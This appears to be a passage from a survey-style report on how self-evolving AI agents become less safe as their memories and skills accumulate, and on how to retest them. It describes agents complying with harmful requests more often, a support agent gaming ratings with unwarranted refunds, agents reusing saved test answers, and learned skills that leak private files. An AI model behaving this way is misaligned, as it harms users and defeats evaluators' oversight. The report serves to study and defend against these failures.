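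Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used snapshots to follow an agent's safety over time. They built its memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400 and so on, and gave each version the same 40 test requests without letting it save anything. Keeping the requests fixed helped separate the effect of memory from changes in the task. In a preliminary run, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, written as the energy company approached collapse. Violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

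Repeated runs also stop being independent if each one starts with the notes from the last. Restoring a snapshot fixes this, but ten tests of one snapshot still measure only one set of notes. Another agent with the same experience might have written better or worse ones. Let $R$ be the number of agents that gather experience separately and $m$ the number of times the tester tests each. If scores vary by $\sigma_L$ between agents and by $\sigma_T$ between tests of one agent, the standard error of the average is

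$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_L^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{Rm}}.$$

With $\sigma_L = 0.06$ and $\sigma_T = 0.04$, testing one agent ten times gives a standard error of 0.061. Testing five agents twice each, also ten tests, gives 0.030 but requires five periods of experience instead of one.

The order of the tasks can also change the score. Mao and colleagues mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones. Agents did harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks when the malicious tasks came first, and in 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last. The final skill libraries were about equally dangerous, but a bad skill learned early could affect more of the later tasks. A tester should therefore shuffle the order between runs and report the spread of scores. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled every interaction, violations still rose with the amount of stored history, so most of the effect came from what the memory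 contained. However, one design, which organizes memories in a tree, became much safer after shuffling.

An agent can save the answers from one test and use them in the next. The International Network warns evaluators about solution files left in the test environment, and an agent's own notes can become such a file. To prevent this, the tester can write new questions or restore a snapshot from before the first test. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and standardizing what an agent may and may not use. Looking up a saved answer may be cheating in one test and the skill being tested in another, so the rules for an agent with memory have to cover its old notes.

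### Safety with an empty memory and after weeks of use

Developers often test safety on a model alone or on a newly installed agent. A few weeks later, the model may receive the same request along with notes and skills that weren't there during the test, and it may respond differently. Good results on ordinary tasks don't show that the agent is still safe either. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) summarizes this as "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence".

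*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same throughout. The agent worked through the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted.

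In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a simulated customer-service agent running Qwen2.5-72B behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. They tested the agent with only ten requests every ten rounds, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the logs make the explanation convincing.

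They also tested tools that agents had made for themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent first got an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a reusable tool for it. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write files where it shouldn't. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction reports "over 76%", but 76% is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. The experiment had no control in which the agent did the second task without its earlier tool, so it shows that self-made tools are often unsafe but not that keeping them made the agents less safe.

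### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Repairing software has little to do with writing harmful code, so the agent may refuse less simply because a longer context distracts the model from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests from the BrowserART benchmark. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

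| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience mattered more than its length. Zhao and colleagues explain that records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but seldom when to stop. They saw no recovery, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

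With a different memory method, the success rate of harmful requests on Agent-SafetyBench's web tasks rose by only 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 34.6% to 37.7%. A change that small in one model could be chance, but all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks.

Part of the change also came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases on a household benchmark that had turned from safe to unsafe. They attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to experience that had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Some of these agents had been safe before only because they failed to carry out the request.

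*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with skill files. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With a harmless skill for household tasks, it recognized the danger but still turned the microwave on. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 points each.

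The increase depended on whether the skill matched the request. Averaged over all model and benchmark combinations, agents took an unsafe action on 43.1% of harmful requests without skills, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with matching ones. With neutral text of the same length, the figure was 39.1%. Better retrieval would therefore probably make the agent both more useful and less safe.

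The number of failures a tester finds also depends on how they count harm. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 requests that an agent had handled safely without skills and unsafely with them. In 24 of these, the agent took a forbidden action but failed to finish the harmful task, so a tester who counted only completed harm would have missed almost half of the new failures.

### Ordinary requests after a bad lesson

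Mao and colleagues examined a different danger, that an agent does something harmful once and later repeats it for a user who never asked for it. In their example, a user tells a coding agent to add a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard set-up on a new copy of the project, and the agent follows its saved skill and sends the files again.

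They tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all running the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Every combination wrote at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The skill-learning method EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks with every agent, while SkillOpt led to almost none.

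When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao's and Zhang's teams found that harmless experience is dangerous, but they gave their agents harmful requests, while Mao's team gave ordinary ones. Harmless experience may make an agent readier to carry out a harmful request without leading it to do harm on its own.

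Private information is an exception. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and copies details into its reply. Nobody attacked the system, and each note was legitimate when the assistant saved it.

In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated medical and university offices, memory caused violations on about 30% to 50% of the test requests when the system searched widely through a long history, and often on 10% to 20% when it kept only recent items. They chose requests on which at least one memory system had failed in a pilot, so these are not everyday rates. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower levels. Their measure also counts only the violations that memory caused, so we can't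 tell from it whether memory prevented others.

### How much of the damage is repairable

Shao and colleagues added one instruction for the coding agent that had begun refusing less often, telling it to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself in the current situation. Successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1% and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that saving examples of refusals also limited the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests more often.

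Checking skills works better, but it can reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later lead to harm. With two learning methods on the agent OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but ordinary task completion fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept completion at 52.0% with harm at 5.3%. A version that judged skills only by their usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, which suggests that many of the dangerous skills weren't very useful.

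Another approach leaves the skills unchanged and checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Zhang and colleagues tested such a guard with Qwen3-30B. Skills raised the rate of unsafe actions on the three benchmarks by 15.4, 7.9 and 12.4 points without the guard, and by 5.3, 0.0 and 3.1 points with it. The guard also made agents without skills safer, but on household tasks an agent with skills and the guard still acted unsafely on 44.0% of harmful requests.

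Learning can make an agent safer than it was at the start. The method in *SkillHarness* (2026) reduced the success rate of attacks on a web agent from 20.0% to 2.5% and raised the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 56.4% to 82.5%. An earlier skill-learning method, ASI, raised the attack success rate from 20.0% to between 67.5% and 77.5%. The percentages imply only about 40 attacks, so 2.5% is one successful attack.

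Most of these experiments used small or older models, and Mao and colleagues used only one model. These experiments are good evidence that a safety result can change with stored state, but not of how much it would change for the strongest agents now in use.

### What should trigger a new test

A company can't assume that last month's results still apply after any of the following changes.

| Change | Why it can matter | What to test again |
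|---|---|---|
| New model | It may use the old notes differently, or follow a bad one more faithfully | The full set of tasks and safety requests, with the current notes and with none |
| Harness update | GPT-5.4 exposed passwords and other credentials in 10% of tests on one agent platform and 30% on another, according to Al-Tawaha and colleagues | The same requests on the same snapshot, before and after the update |
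| Growth in stored state | Helpful notes can become harmful, as they did by step 400 for an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* | A fixed set of requests on a current snapshot, compared with an empty memory |
| New group of users | One group's information becomes available when another group asks a similar question | Privacy requests, and new questions from the new group's work |
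| New tool or permission | An old skill may now be able to change data that it could previously only read | Every saved skill that could use the new access |

Testing on a regular schedule isn't enough. In the refund case, a single rewarded mistake changed the agent's behaviour within ten rounds. An unusual rating, a complaint or an action that a guard blocked should also prompt a test, starting with the notes the agent saved around that time.

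If the database agent answers 100 questions a day and writes a note after each, it changes 100 times a day. Comparing three versions took 600 questions, so no company will repeat the comparison after every note. The International Network acknowledges that evaluators often have limited resources and that what they should do first is still an open question.

One answer is to run a small check often and the full test rarely. The size of the small check determines what it can rule out. If an agent fails a fraction $p$ of the time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is

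$$(1-p)^n.$$

An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all of 20 tests. To be 95% sure of catching an agent that fails 5% of the time, a tester needs about 60 tests, or about 300 if the agent fails 1% of the time. A nightly check of 60 requests would therefore detect a sudden, severe drop in performance but could easily miss a rare leak of private data.

The company can also limit how much the agent changes between tests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default for agent memory. For the database agent, the harness could add each day's notes to the main file only after a copy of the agent with those notes has passed the nightly check. The agent would benefit from each lesson a day late. The company could accept this delay for a note about price units, but probably not for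 a correction to a note already causing wrong answers. Someone would therefore need a way to approve urgent changes by hand.
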